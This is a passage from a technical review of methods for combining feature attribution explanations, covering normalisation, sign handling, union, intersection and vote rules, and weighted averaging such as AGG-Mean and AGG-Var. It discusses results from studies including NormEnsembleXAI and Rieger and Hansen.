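LIME and KernelSHAP don't need pooling, because they can alter whole words or patches from the start. To compare the two approaches in speech, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained the same model with nine random seeds and measured how much of the top 20% of each attribution two runs shared. On tasks that depend on particular words, pooling fine-grained scores into words left the overlap at 0.6 or below, while altering whole words raised it considerably. Altering whole words did not help when the task was to identify a speaker or their gender, where the evidence is probably spread over the whole recording. When LIME worked on 10-millisecond slices of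 sound, the overlap was barely above chance in most cases.

In tabular data, the analyst can add up the SHAP scores of the columns that encode one feature, such as "owns home", "rents" and "has a mortgage" for housing status. If LIME's slopes are per standard deviation, the analyst needs to multiply each one by how many standard deviations the applicant's value is above or below the average to get an approximate contribution in the same units as SHAP.

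### Whether to keep the signs

If one explainer gives a feature +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the signed mean is 0, the same as for a feature that both score as irrelevant. The mean of the absolute scores is 0.4, the same as if both had given it +0.4. Neither mean shows that the explainers disagree about the direction of the feature's effect. Vascotto and colleagues point out that scores of ν, ν and −2ν also cancel to zero, although each is at least ν in size.

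Signs are worth keeping when the user needs to know whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, as a rejected applicant does, and when every explainer gives signs with the same meaning. Anchor and attention weights have no signs. If the combination includes them, the analyst has to either take absolute values everywhere or combine only sizes and report the direction from the other explainers. In either case, it helps to list the features whose signs conflict, because the combined score hides the conflict.

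### Normalisation

Without normalisation, the explainer with the largest numbers dominates an average. For an attribution φ with d features, the main options are:

Sum: φᵢ / Σ|φⱼ|

Standardisation: (φᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Median and interquartile range: (φᵢ − median) / (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

Second moment: φᵢ / √(Σφⱼ² / d)

The sum needs absolute values in the denominator, as in *MESD* (2026), because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel to nearly zero. For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the four methods give:

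| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Standardisation | −0.84 | −0.56 | 1.40 |
| Median and interquartile range | −0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Second moment | 0.19 | 0.37 | 1.68 |

Standardisation first subtracts the mean, which can reverse signs. Attributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.4, so they become −0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. Two features that supported the prediction now seem to oppose it, and feature 1 outranks feature 2 by absolute size. Subtracting the median causes similar problems. Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, justify second-moment scaling because zero means that a feature contributed nothing, so a normalisation should equalise distances from zero.

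Centring does less harm if the analyst averages the scores and then sorts them by signed value. Subtracting an explainer's mean shifts all of its scores equally, so every feature's average shifts by the same amount and the order stays the same. The order can change if the analyst takes the maximum or minimum across explainers instead, because each explainer's scores shift by a different amount.

The sum and second-moment methods both keep the signs but treat sparse explainers differently. Suppose one explainer divides its weight equally among 5 of 100 words and another divides it equally among all 100. After normalising by the sum, the sparse explainer's scores are 20 times as large as the other's (0.2 against 0.01), so it alone determines the top five words. Second-moment scaling reduces the ratio to about 4.5. Scaling by the interquartile range fails for such an explainer because at least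 three quarters of its scores are zero, which makes the range zero.

*WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) uses min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. This is safe only if the scores are absolute values. Signed scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.3 would become 0, 0.63 and 1, which puts the irrelevant feature well above the one with the strongest effect.

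Analysts also have to decide whether to normalise each explanation separately or use one scale per explainer for the whole dataset. Separate normalisation gives every explanation the same total size, so if a prediction hardly differs from the baseline and its scores are mostly noise, they will look as strong as any others. Using one scale per explainer preserves the differences in size between explanations.

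### An early systematic test

Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) compared normalisations in *NormEnsembleXAI*. They ran twelve explainers on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 10 ImageNet photographs from each of 50 classes. They paired each of three normalisations with the maximum, minimum and mean across explainers, and also tried the maximum by absolute value. They computed each explainer's normalising statistics over all images.

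Pixel flipping is the deletion test described earlier. The random-logit test measures how similar an explanation stays when it is computed for a different class. The Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the attribution relative to a small change in the input. The pointing game is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's outline. Lower scores are better for the first three measures, and higher scores are better for sparseness and the pointing game.

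| Normalisation | Combination | Pixel flipping | Random logit | Lipschitz | Sparseness | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Maximum | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.359 | 0.670 |
| | Minimum | 0.058 | 0.631 | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.638 |
| | Mean | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.790 |
| | Absolute maximum | 0.024 | 0.682 | 0.196 | 0.275 | 0.700 |
| Median and interquartile range | Maximum | 0.064 | 0.480 | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.750 |
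| | Minimum | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.635 |
| | Mean | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| | Absolute maximum | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.956 | 0.692 | 0.710 |
| Second moment | Maximum | 0.022 | 0.582 | 0.218 | 0.311 | 0.660 |
| | Minimum | 0.078 | 0.599 | 0.189 | 0.364 | 0.570 |
| | Mean | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.790 |
| | Absolute maximum | 0.023 | 0.658 | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.680 |

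Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues write that the mean consistently gave the highest scores, but their table only partly supports this. The mean was best on the random-logit test under all three normalisations and on the pointing game under two. The maximum was marginally better than the mean on pixel flipping with standardisation. The mean had the worst Lipschitz estimate under all three.

The mean attribution scored the same on pixel flipping and the pointing game with standardisation as with second-moment scaling. This is expected, because the study's version of second-moment scaling divides by the standard deviation and so differs from standardisation only in not centring the attributions. Centring doesn't change the order of the pixels in an average, and both tests depend on that order. The documentation of Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, instead defines second-moment scaling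 by distances from zero, as in the formula above. The two versions agree only when the attributions average zero, so the study did not test second-moment scaling in its original form.

Scaling by the interquartile range did badly on pixel flipping and on the Lipschitz estimate. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute the Lipschitz result to the median and interquartile range not being smooth functions. Another explanation is that an explainer with most of its scores near zero has a tiny interquartile range, so dividing by it inflates the few large scores, and that explainer then dominates the combination. This would fit more of the table, including the unusually high sparseness.

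They then compared the two best averages with two more complex methods, Autoweighted and SupervisedXAI. Autoweighted weights explainers by their measured stability and consistency. SupervisedXAI trains a regression to reproduce human-drawn outlines of objects.

| | Pixel flipping | Random logit | Lipschitz | Sparseness | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the single explainers | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.720 |
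| Autoweighted | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.760 |
| SupervisedXAI, unweighted | 0.104 | 0.757 | 0.217 | 0.393 | 0.760 |
| SupervisedXAI, images weighted | 0.102 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.810 |
| Mean, standardisation | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.790 |
| Mean, second moment | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.790 |

The plain mean matched Autoweighted on pixel flipping but took only about 0.1 seconds to combine the finished explanations, compared with 49 seconds for Autoweighted and 42 for SupervisedXAI trained on 500 samples. SupervisedXAI had the highest pointing-game score but the worst pixel-flipping score, about twice that of the average single explainer. It learns where people see objects, which differs from what the model uses, and its highest attributions tended to fall in the centre of the image. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues found no statistical difference between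 the combined methods on the pointing game.

The first row of this comparison is the average of the twelve explainers, not the best of them. On every measure, at least one individual explainer beat the combined methods, but a different one each time. The study therefore supports combining explainers to do reasonably well on all five measures, but not to beat a well-chosen explainer on any one of them. It covers only one network, and the captions mention a second image collection, COCO, that is missing from the description of the experiment.

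*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) combines normalised word scores by taking their mean or maximum, then uses the result to train a text classifier. The mean gave higher accuracy than the maximum in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than one percentage point. However, accuracy after training is only indirect evidence about the quality of an explanation.

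### Scores, ranks or top-k sets

Combining scores makes sense when they have the same meaning, as when two explainers divide the same change in the same output among the features. Ranks are safer when only the order is comparable. They need no normalisation, since rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change them, but they do need a rule for ties. LIME often gives most features a score of exactly zero, and these features should share an average rank because any order among them would be arbitrary.

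Top-k sets suit explainers such as Anchor that only select features, and cases where explainers agree on which features matter but not on their order. The SHAP and LIME rankings in Pratama and Tseng's credit study may be such a case, though their overlap was only modestly above chance. Sets discard the most information. When Pratama and Tseng gave a language model only four features of each prediction to explain, those four accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution on average. The choice of k is also partly arbitrary. Banegas-Luna and colleagues note that a small k may reveal no pattern across explainers, while a large k includes features with very low scores.

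### Which explainers to admit

Including near-duplicate explainers counts the same view more than once. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, the mean of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values was (0.75, 0.25). Adding a second Shapley explainer changes the mean to (0.67, 0.33), although it adds no new information. In a majority vote among three explainers, two duplicates always determine the result.

Several of the twelve explainers in *NormEnsembleXAI* are closely related. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, while occlusion and feature ablation both replace part of the input and record the change in output. Other duplicates are harder to spot, and Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which differently named methods give the same attributions. For example, one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a network, equals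 the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

High agreement does not prove that two explainers are duplicates. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on banking queries. The two methods share much of their procedure, which explains some of this agreement, but some may arise because both are right. Dropping explainers just because they agree would discard real corroboration. It is better to group them by how they work, average within each group, and then combine the groups.

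Unstable explainers add noise to a combination, so Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of theirs. To measure stability, they compared each explanation of a neural network's prediction with explanations for similar inputs that had the same prediction, and averaged the rank correlations. Across five datasets, the averages were 0.18 to 0.56 for LIME and 0.09 to 0.36 for SHAP, against 0.79 to 0.98 for DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input.

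This doesn't justify excluding LIME and SHAP everywhere. KernelSHAP was almost perfectly repeatable in Patel's tests, but those changed only the random seed, whereas Vascotto and colleagues changed the input. If scores vary between runs on the same input, a larger sample will reduce the noise. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking each explainer against a run that uses more computation before treating a disagreement as real. If scores still vary between similar inputs, they may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour, and excluding the explainer would then make the combination look more stable than the model is.

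Stability alone is also a poor criterion for choosing which methods to combine, as the guided backpropagation example showed. Faithfulness measured on separate data is a better one. Saifullah and colleagues ranked 13 explainers on document models and found that occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients had the best average faithfulness, while plain gradients and guided backpropagation were among the worst on most measures. An equal-weight average of all 13 would give the worst explainers as much influence as the best.

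## Union, intersection and vote thresholds

The simplest way to combine explainers is to ignore their scores and count how many of them put a feature in their top-k set. The union keeps every feature that at least one explainer selects, the intersection keeps only those that all of them select, and a majority vote keeps those that more than half select. In the eight-feature example, where A to D are relevant, the top-4 sets were {A, B, C, E}, {A, C, D, F} and {A, B, E, G}:

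| Strategy | Features kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Intersection | A | 1/1 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Majority (two of three) | A, B, C, E | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The union contains all four relevant features, but it includes every feature except H, and seven features picked at random would have an expected precision of 0.50. The intersection contains no irrelevant features but misses three of the four relevant ones. The majority set happens to match explainer 1's top-4 set, so voting doesn't beat the best single explainer here. It would still help someone who might otherwise have picked explainer 3.

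Pirie describes a stricter filter from Roy and colleagues, which reports only the top-k features to which the explainers also give the same sign. This is useful if the reader needs to know the direction of each effect. The filter reduces disagreement by leaving out the features that explainers disagree about, so lower disagreement is not evidence that the explanation has improved.

### Weighted presence

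Votes can also have different weights. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, give each explainer m a weight w and keep feature f if its weighted presence exceeds a threshold τ:

Σ over m of wₘ χₘ(f) / Σ over m of wₘ > τ

In the formula, χₘ(f) is 1 if explainer m selects feature f and 0 otherwise. The formula was used to merge rules about time series, with weights from a quality measure such as rule confidence, but it works for any top-k sets.

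In the example, weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 are proportional to the three explainers' precision. For a real model, an analyst would have to use something measurable, such as faithfulness. With these weights, A has a weighted presence of 1, C has 0.75, B and E have 0.625, D and F have 0.375, and G has 0.25. A higher threshold removes more of them:

| Threshold τ | Features kept | Precision | Recall |
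|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G (union) | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.25 to just below 0.375 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.375 to just below 0.625 | A, B, C, E (majority) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 to just below 0.75 | A, C | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to just below 1 | A (intersection) | 1 | 0.25 |

Union, majority and intersection are therefore the same rule at different values of τ, with τ = 0.5 giving the majority. The unequal weights also produce two sets that equal votes can't. For example, G drops out before D and F because only the explainer with the lowest weight selected it.

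With three explainers and a threshold of 0.5, tuning the weights usually makes no difference. If every explainer has less than half of the total weight, any two outweigh the third, and the result is the ordinary majority set. If one explainer has more than half, the result is that explainer's own set.

Equal voting is risky when one source is poor. Banegas-Luna and colleagues combined the explanations of several models by equal vote. Voting ranked all the expected features at the top on both of their binary classification datasets. It did badly on three other datasets, the only ones where a nearest-neighbour model had performed poorly in training.

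### Maximum and minimum scores

Taking a feature's maximum or minimum score across explainers gives a graded version of the union or intersection. Suppose the scores are absolute values on a common scale, and every explainer selects the features that score at least t. The union then contains the features whose maximum is at least t, and the intersection contains those whose minimum is at least t. With an odd number of explainers, a majority vote selects the features whose median is at least t. The maximum, minimum and median each rank the features, so the analyst can choose how many to keep and compare strategies with the same number of features.

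In the example, A, C, B and E have the four highest minimums, so the top four features by minimum match the majority set, whereas the intersection kept only A. A, B and C have the three highest maximums, followed by a tie at 0.18 between D, which is relevant, and G, which is not. G ranks this high only because of explainer 3. A single inflated score can raise the maximum, so the maximum depends heavily on how the analyst normalised the scores.

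The correspondence fails for signed scores. If one explainer scores a feature +0.4 and another scores it −0.4, the minimum is −0.4, which looks like strong evidence against the prediction even though the explainers disagree.

### False selections against missed features

A small probability model shows how much each strategy gains and loses. Suppose each of three explainers selects a relevant feature with probability p, independently of the others. The feature enters the union unless all three miss it, and enters the intersection only if all three select it. The probabilities are:

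Union: 1 − (1 − p)³

Intersection: p³

Majority: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The same formulas apply to an irrelevant feature, with its own selection probability q in place of p. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, with 10 relevant and 40 irrelevant features, the expected results are as follows, taking precision as expected true selections divided by all expected selections:

| | True selections | False selections | Precision | Recall |
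|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer | 7.00 | 8.00 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Union | 9.73 | 19.52 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Intersection | 3.43 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Majority | 7.84 | 4.16 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Compared with one explainer, the union adds fewer than three relevant features and more than eleven irrelevant ones. The intersection removes nearly all the irrelevant features but loses half of the relevant ones. Only the majority vote improves both precision and recall, because voting raises selection probabilities that are already above one half and lowers those below it. The majority vote is therefore less likely than a single explainer to select relevant features that are hard to detect. If each explainer found a relevant feature only 40% of the time, the majority would find it 35% of the time.

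Real explainers don't err independently, since they explain the same model and often share parts of their procedure. Suppose that for each feature there is a one-half chance that all three explainers make the same choice, and otherwise they choose independently. Each explainer is as good as before, but the correlation between any two explainers' choices is now 0.5. Every expected count moves halfway back towards that of a single explainer:

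| | True selections | False selections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 8.37 | 13.76 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Intersection | 5.22 | 4.16 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Majority | 7.42 | 6.08 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Correlation harms the intersection most. Its false selections rise thirteenfold, and its precision falls to about that of the majority vote, which finds many more of the relevant features. The less independent the explainers are, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a feature is relevant, and this agreement is the usual argument for the intersection.

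The intersection also drops any feature the explainers disagree on, as if selecting it were an error. For the function min(x₁, x₂) discussed earlier, Integrated Gradients gave all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values divided it equally. The intersection of the features with non-zero scores therefore drops x₂, although removing x₂ changes the output as much as removing x₁. The review *Machine learning approaches for biomarker discovery using single-cell RNA sequencing* (2026) describes the same effect in genetics, where consensus voting filters out genes that are highly predictive according to one method but not the others. That may be a good trade for a biologist who can follow up only a few genes, but it omits information needed by someone who wants to know everything a model relied on.

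### Empty intersections, growing unions and the choice of k

Adding explainers makes unions larger and intersections smaller. With five independent explainers of the same quality as above, the union would contain, on average, 26.9 of the 40 irrelevant features, and the intersection would keep only 1.7 of the 10 relevant ones. The majority vote would improve, selecting 8.4 relevant features and 2.3 irrelevant ones on average. The chance of an empty intersection would be 1% with three explainers, 16% with five and 42% with seven.

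Intersections can be small even with two explainers. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings. The Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by that of the union) ranged from 0.185 to 0.280 across models, with a mean of 0.239. For two lists of 20 features, that mean would give about 8 features in the intersection and 32 in the union.

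Problems also arise when the methods select very different numbers of features. *Feature Selection of OMIC Data by Ensemble Swarm Intelligence Based Approaches* (2022) combines search algorithms that choose features from DNA methylation data. Some of the intersections were empty, so there was no accuracy to report for them. One algorithm selected over 2,000 times as many features as another, and a union of the two is almost the same as the larger set. Using the same k for every explainer avoids this imbalance, but the result then depends on k, as the eight-feature example shows:

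| k | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | none |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G | A, B | A |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | A, B, C, E | A |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |

The union at k = 2 and the intersection at k = 5 are the same set. An analyst can therefore compare the two strategies at equal size by using a different k for each.

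Researchers have tried to replace the fixed cut-off with one that depends on the data. *Ensemble feature selection with data-driven thresholding for Alzheimer's disease biomarker discovery* (Spooner, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) lists fixed cut-offs from earlier work that range from 0.2% to 50% of the features. None of them guarantees that the selected features are relevant. One alternative is to cut at the largest gap between consecutive scores, but this can leave a very small or very large set. Another is to add random probes, which are copies of features with their values shuffled, and discard any feature that ranks below them. The model has to be trained with the probes among its inputs, so this method doesn't suit explaining a model that has already been trained.

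The MedRank algorithm, which Spooner and colleagues also describe, reads all the rankings in parallel from the top and outputs a feature once it has appeared in more than half of them. In the example, it outputs A at the first position, B at the second, C and E at the fourth, and D at the fifth. The analyst chooses only the length of the final list, not a separate k for each explainer, though ties such as the one between C and E still need a rule.

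### Ensemble feature selection

Unions, intersections and votes were already common in ensemble feature selection, which combines several methods for choosing a model's inputs. Spooner and colleagues credit the first such ensemble to Saeys and colleagues, who ran a selection method on 40 random resamples of the data, added up each feature's ranks, and kept the top 1% or 5%. These selections were generally more stable than those from a single run, with similar predictive accuracy. Other researchers combined different methods instead of resamples. *Identification of clinical factors related to prediction of alcohol use disorder* (2022), for example, takes both the union and the intersection of the features that three statistical filters select.

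Feature selection succeeds if a new model trained on the selected features predicts well, so dropping one of two interchangeable features does no harm. But an explanation describes an existing model, which may use both. High accuracy after selection is therefore only indirect evidence that a set operation would produce a good explanation.

Cantaş Türkiş (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for the prediction of Alzheimer's disease-related cognitive impairment*, tested an intersection on data from 333 people with 130 candidate predictors, mostly proteins in spinal fluid. The Lasso selected 16 predictors. Boruta, which keeps features that are more important in a random forest than shuffled copies of the features, selected 25. The two sets shared 12 predictors. The best model's area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.958 with the Lasso set, 0.945 with the Boruta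 set and 0.954 with the intersection. None of the differences was significant, but the test set had only about 100 people, too few to detect a small loss. The intersection also dropped phosphorylated tau, a well-known marker of Alzheimer's disease, because the Lasso had kept only total tau.

In *Leveraging Multi-Model Machine Learning Algorithms for Tumor–Normal Classification and Discovery of Biomarkers*, Alawad, Fertel and Hicks (2026) intersected three lists of genes that distinguish colorectal tumours from normal tissue. The lists came from the built-in importance scores of tree-based models, SHAP, and the coefficients of linear models.

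| Lists that contain the gene | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| All three | 58 |
| Trees and SHAP | 682 |
| SHAP and coefficients | 189 |
| Trees only | 267 |
| SHAP only | 104 |
| Coefficients only | 66 |

If the counts of genes shared by two lists exclude the 58 genes in all three, as is usual in a Venn diagram, the union has 1,366 genes. A two-of-three vote would keep 929 of them, and the intersection keeps 58 (4%). Alawad and colleagues report a cut-off of 250 genes, but by these counts the lists contain 1,007, 1,033 and 313 genes, possibly because each list pools the top 250 genes of several models.

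The tree and SHAP lists come from the same five tree-based models, so their votes are strongly correlated. Nearly three quarters of the genes that would pass a two-of-three vote are in those two lists but not in the linear list. The linear models are the only separate source, and they largely determine which genes reach the intersection.

Alawad and colleagues found that earlier publications had linked 51 of the 58 genes in the intersection to colorectal cancer. They don't give that share for genes outside the intersection, so this doesn't show that the intersection chose better genes than the union or the vote would have. All the lists could also share an error, because the tumour samples came from one research project and 822 of the 876 normal samples came from another. Some genes may therefore distinguish the projects rather than the tissues. On outside data, the random forest recognised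 all 58 tumours but classified 18 of the 40 normal samples as tumours.

In intrusion detection, Berrezzek, Djellali and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Hybrid Feature Selection for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Medical Things*, combine a set A, from a model's built-in importance scores, with a set B, from SHAP. They keep the intersection of A and B plus 95% of the rest of A. On network traffic with 40 features, a boosted-tree model had the following accuracy after they had filtered out highly correlated features:

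| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features | 99.6% |
| Built-in importance (A) | 99.5% |
| SHAP (B) | 96.2% |
| Combination (13 features) | 98.5% |

The combination made nearly four times as many errors as the full model and three times as many as built-in importance alone. But for a random forest, it reached 97.8% with five features, compared with 97.0% for built-in importance and 97.6% for SHAP. Berrezzek and colleagues don't report how many features A and B contained, so the strategies may differ mainly in how many features they select.

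The formula also gives SHAP almost no influence. The intersection and the rest of A together make up A, so the strategy keeps nearly all of A and adds nothing from B. Its results should therefore be close to those of built-in importance alone. The formula doesn't explain why, without the correlation filter, the boosted-tree combination scored 96.0%, the same as SHAP and well below the 99.4% for built-in importance.

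Pratama and Tseng consider a union or intersection more defensible than averaging scores when explaining a credit-risk model. The union of their SHAP and LIME top-10 lists would keep 12 of the 17 features, while the intersection would drop LIME's highest-ranked feature, outright home ownership.

Other papers use vote counts. *Two-Stage Gamified Digital Assessment for Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening* (2026) keeps the questionnaire items ranked in the SHAP top 10 by at least three of four models, which left five items. In *Ensemble Feature Selection for Network Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI*, Bibers and Abdallah (2025) combine the rankings of five explainers according to how often the explainers select each feature.

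### Other kinds of vote

"Majority vote" can also refer to a way of averaging scores. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2021), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, rank the features under nine combinations of model and explainer, find each feature's most common rank, and average the scores from the combinations that gave it that rank. They tested this on 45 synthetic datasets with known importances. The mean absolute errors, where lower is better, depended on how many features were informative:

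| | 20% informative | 100% informative |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP alone | 0.022 | 0.173 |
| Plain mean | 0.021 | 0.157 |
| Their majority vote | 0.031 | 0.127 |

Their vote was best when every feature mattered but worse than SHAP alone when only a few did. A likely reason is that irrelevant features all score close to zero, so their ranks are nearly arbitrary and agreement on a rank means little. These results are not direct evidence about votes on top-k sets.

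The number of explainers that support a prediction can also help decide whether to trust it. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, counted how many of three explainers highlighted the parasite in an image. An explainer counted as supporting the prediction if its top quarter of pixels overlapped enough with the box annotators had drawn around the parasite. Accuracy was 73.8% when no explainers supported the prediction and 89.5% when all three did. It was 86.2% with at least two and 78.9% with fewer, a gap of 7.3 percentage points that was the same on the 60 test images.

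Adding the vote count to the model's confidence only slightly improved the separation of correct from incorrect predictions, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.024. Some of the relationship may come from the size of the parasite, because the test requires the shared area to be at least half of the combined area, which is possible only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the cropped image. A new patient's image would also have no annotated box, so a clinic would need another way to locate the parasite before counting the votes.

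## Averaging and weighting attribution scores

Unions, intersections and votes ignore how large the scores are. Averaging uses their size: the analyst gives each explainer a weight, usually convex weights (non-negative and adding up to one), and adds up the weighted scores. In the eight-feature example, where A to D are relevant, the result depends on the weights:

| Weights on explainers 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Top-4 set |
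|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.020 | {A, B, C, E} |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.020 | {A, B, C, D} |

Equal weights select the same features as the majority vote and as explainer 1 alone. With a weight of 0.6 on explainer 2, the combination finds all four relevant features, which no single explainer does. This works because explainer 2 scores D highly and the other two make up for its low score for B. If explainers 1 and 3 share the remaining weight equally, any weight from 0.42 to 0.83 on explainer 2 selects the same four features. But explainers 1 and 2 have the same precision, and nothing in the scores justifies giving explainer 2 more weight. The methods below differ mainly in where the weights come from.

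### Equal weights: AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed two simple averages for image explanations. AGG-Mean scales each explainer's map so that its scores sum to one, then takes the plain mean. AGG-Var also divides each feature's mean by a measure of disagreement:

AGG-Varᵢ = φ̄ᵢ / (σᵢ + ε)

Here φ̄ᵢ is the mean score of feature i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores across explainers, and ε is a constant. The division lowers the scores of features that explainers disagree about.

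The ranking can depend heavily on ε. In the eight-feature example, all three explainers give the irrelevant feature H a score of 0.02, so its standard deviation is zero. With ε = 0.001, H gets a score of 20 and A only 7.6, so the least important feature ranks first because its three scores are identical. Rieger and Hansen avoid this by setting ε to ten times the average standard deviation. In the example, that makes ε 0.47, and the divisors range only from 0.47 to 0.55, so AGG-Var makes only a small correction to AGG-Mean and ranks the features in the same order.

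### Why the mean beats the average explainer

To justify averaging, Rieger and Hansen suppose that a true attribution φ* exists and measure each explainer's error by its squared distance from φ*. The difference between explainer j and the truth has two parts:

φⱼ − φ* = (φⱼ − φ̄) + (φ̄ − φ*)

Squaring this gives the two squared parts plus twice their product. Averaged over the J explainers, the product disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

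(1/J) Σ ‖φⱼ − φ*‖² = ‖φ̄ − φ*‖² + (1/J) Σ ‖φⱼ − φ̄‖²

The explainers' average error equals the error of their mean plus their average squared distance from that mean. This distance can't be negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the explainers' average error. The two errors are equal only if all the explainers agree exactly.

The result does not say that the mean beats the best explainer, or that it is close to the truth. Suppose the true score of a single feature is 0.5:

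| Scores from three explainers | Mean | Average error | Error of the mean | Smallest error of an explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.040 |

In the top row, the errors have opposite signs, so they cancel when averaged. In the middle row, one explainer is exactly right, and averaging it with the others makes the score less accurate. In the bottom row, every explainer scores the feature too high. Averaging removes the scatter around 0.8 but not the shared error of 0.3.

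The equation also holds for any φ*, including a list of random numbers. The mean of several attributions is at least as close to those numbers as the attributions are on average. The guarantee comes from the geometry of squared distances, so it is not evidence that the attributions reflect anything real.

### Early tests on images

Rieger and Hansen tested both averages on five image networks. The averages combined five explainers: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a network's convolutional layers. They cut each image into about 300 segments, replaced the segments with the highest attribution scores first, and measured how quickly the model's output fell. An explanation was rated higher if the output fell faster.

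| Network | Average of the five | Best of the five | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Rieger and Hansen state in their caption that both averages surpass every single explainer on every network, but on ResNet50 AGG-Mean only ties with guided backpropagation. On the other four networks, AGG-Mean beats the best explainer, which is more than the decomposition guarantees. The decomposition doesn't apply to this test, because the test uses only the order of the segments. On two collections of small grey images, MNIST and FashionMNIST, the averages performed about as well as the best single explainers or slightly better. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explainers disagree less on easy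 tasks, which leaves less for averaging to improve.

Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with the image regions that ten people had marked as important. They write that neither average surpassed the best single explainer, but in their table AGG-Var did so on all three networks, for example with a cosine similarity of 0.67 against 0.60 on VGG19. Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two best explainers on this test, gave 0.65 to 0.70, against 0.63 to 0.66 for AGG-Mean with all five. Leaving out weak explainers helped, although they picked the pair after seeing the scores.

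Their other experiments concern deliberate manipulation. An attacker who knows a network's weights can change an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation resembles that of a different image. A company could use this to hide that its model relies on something it shouldn't. In one test, the attacker knew the exact combination of methods, an average of the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. In another, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image.

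| | Rise in correlation with the attacker's target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 21% |
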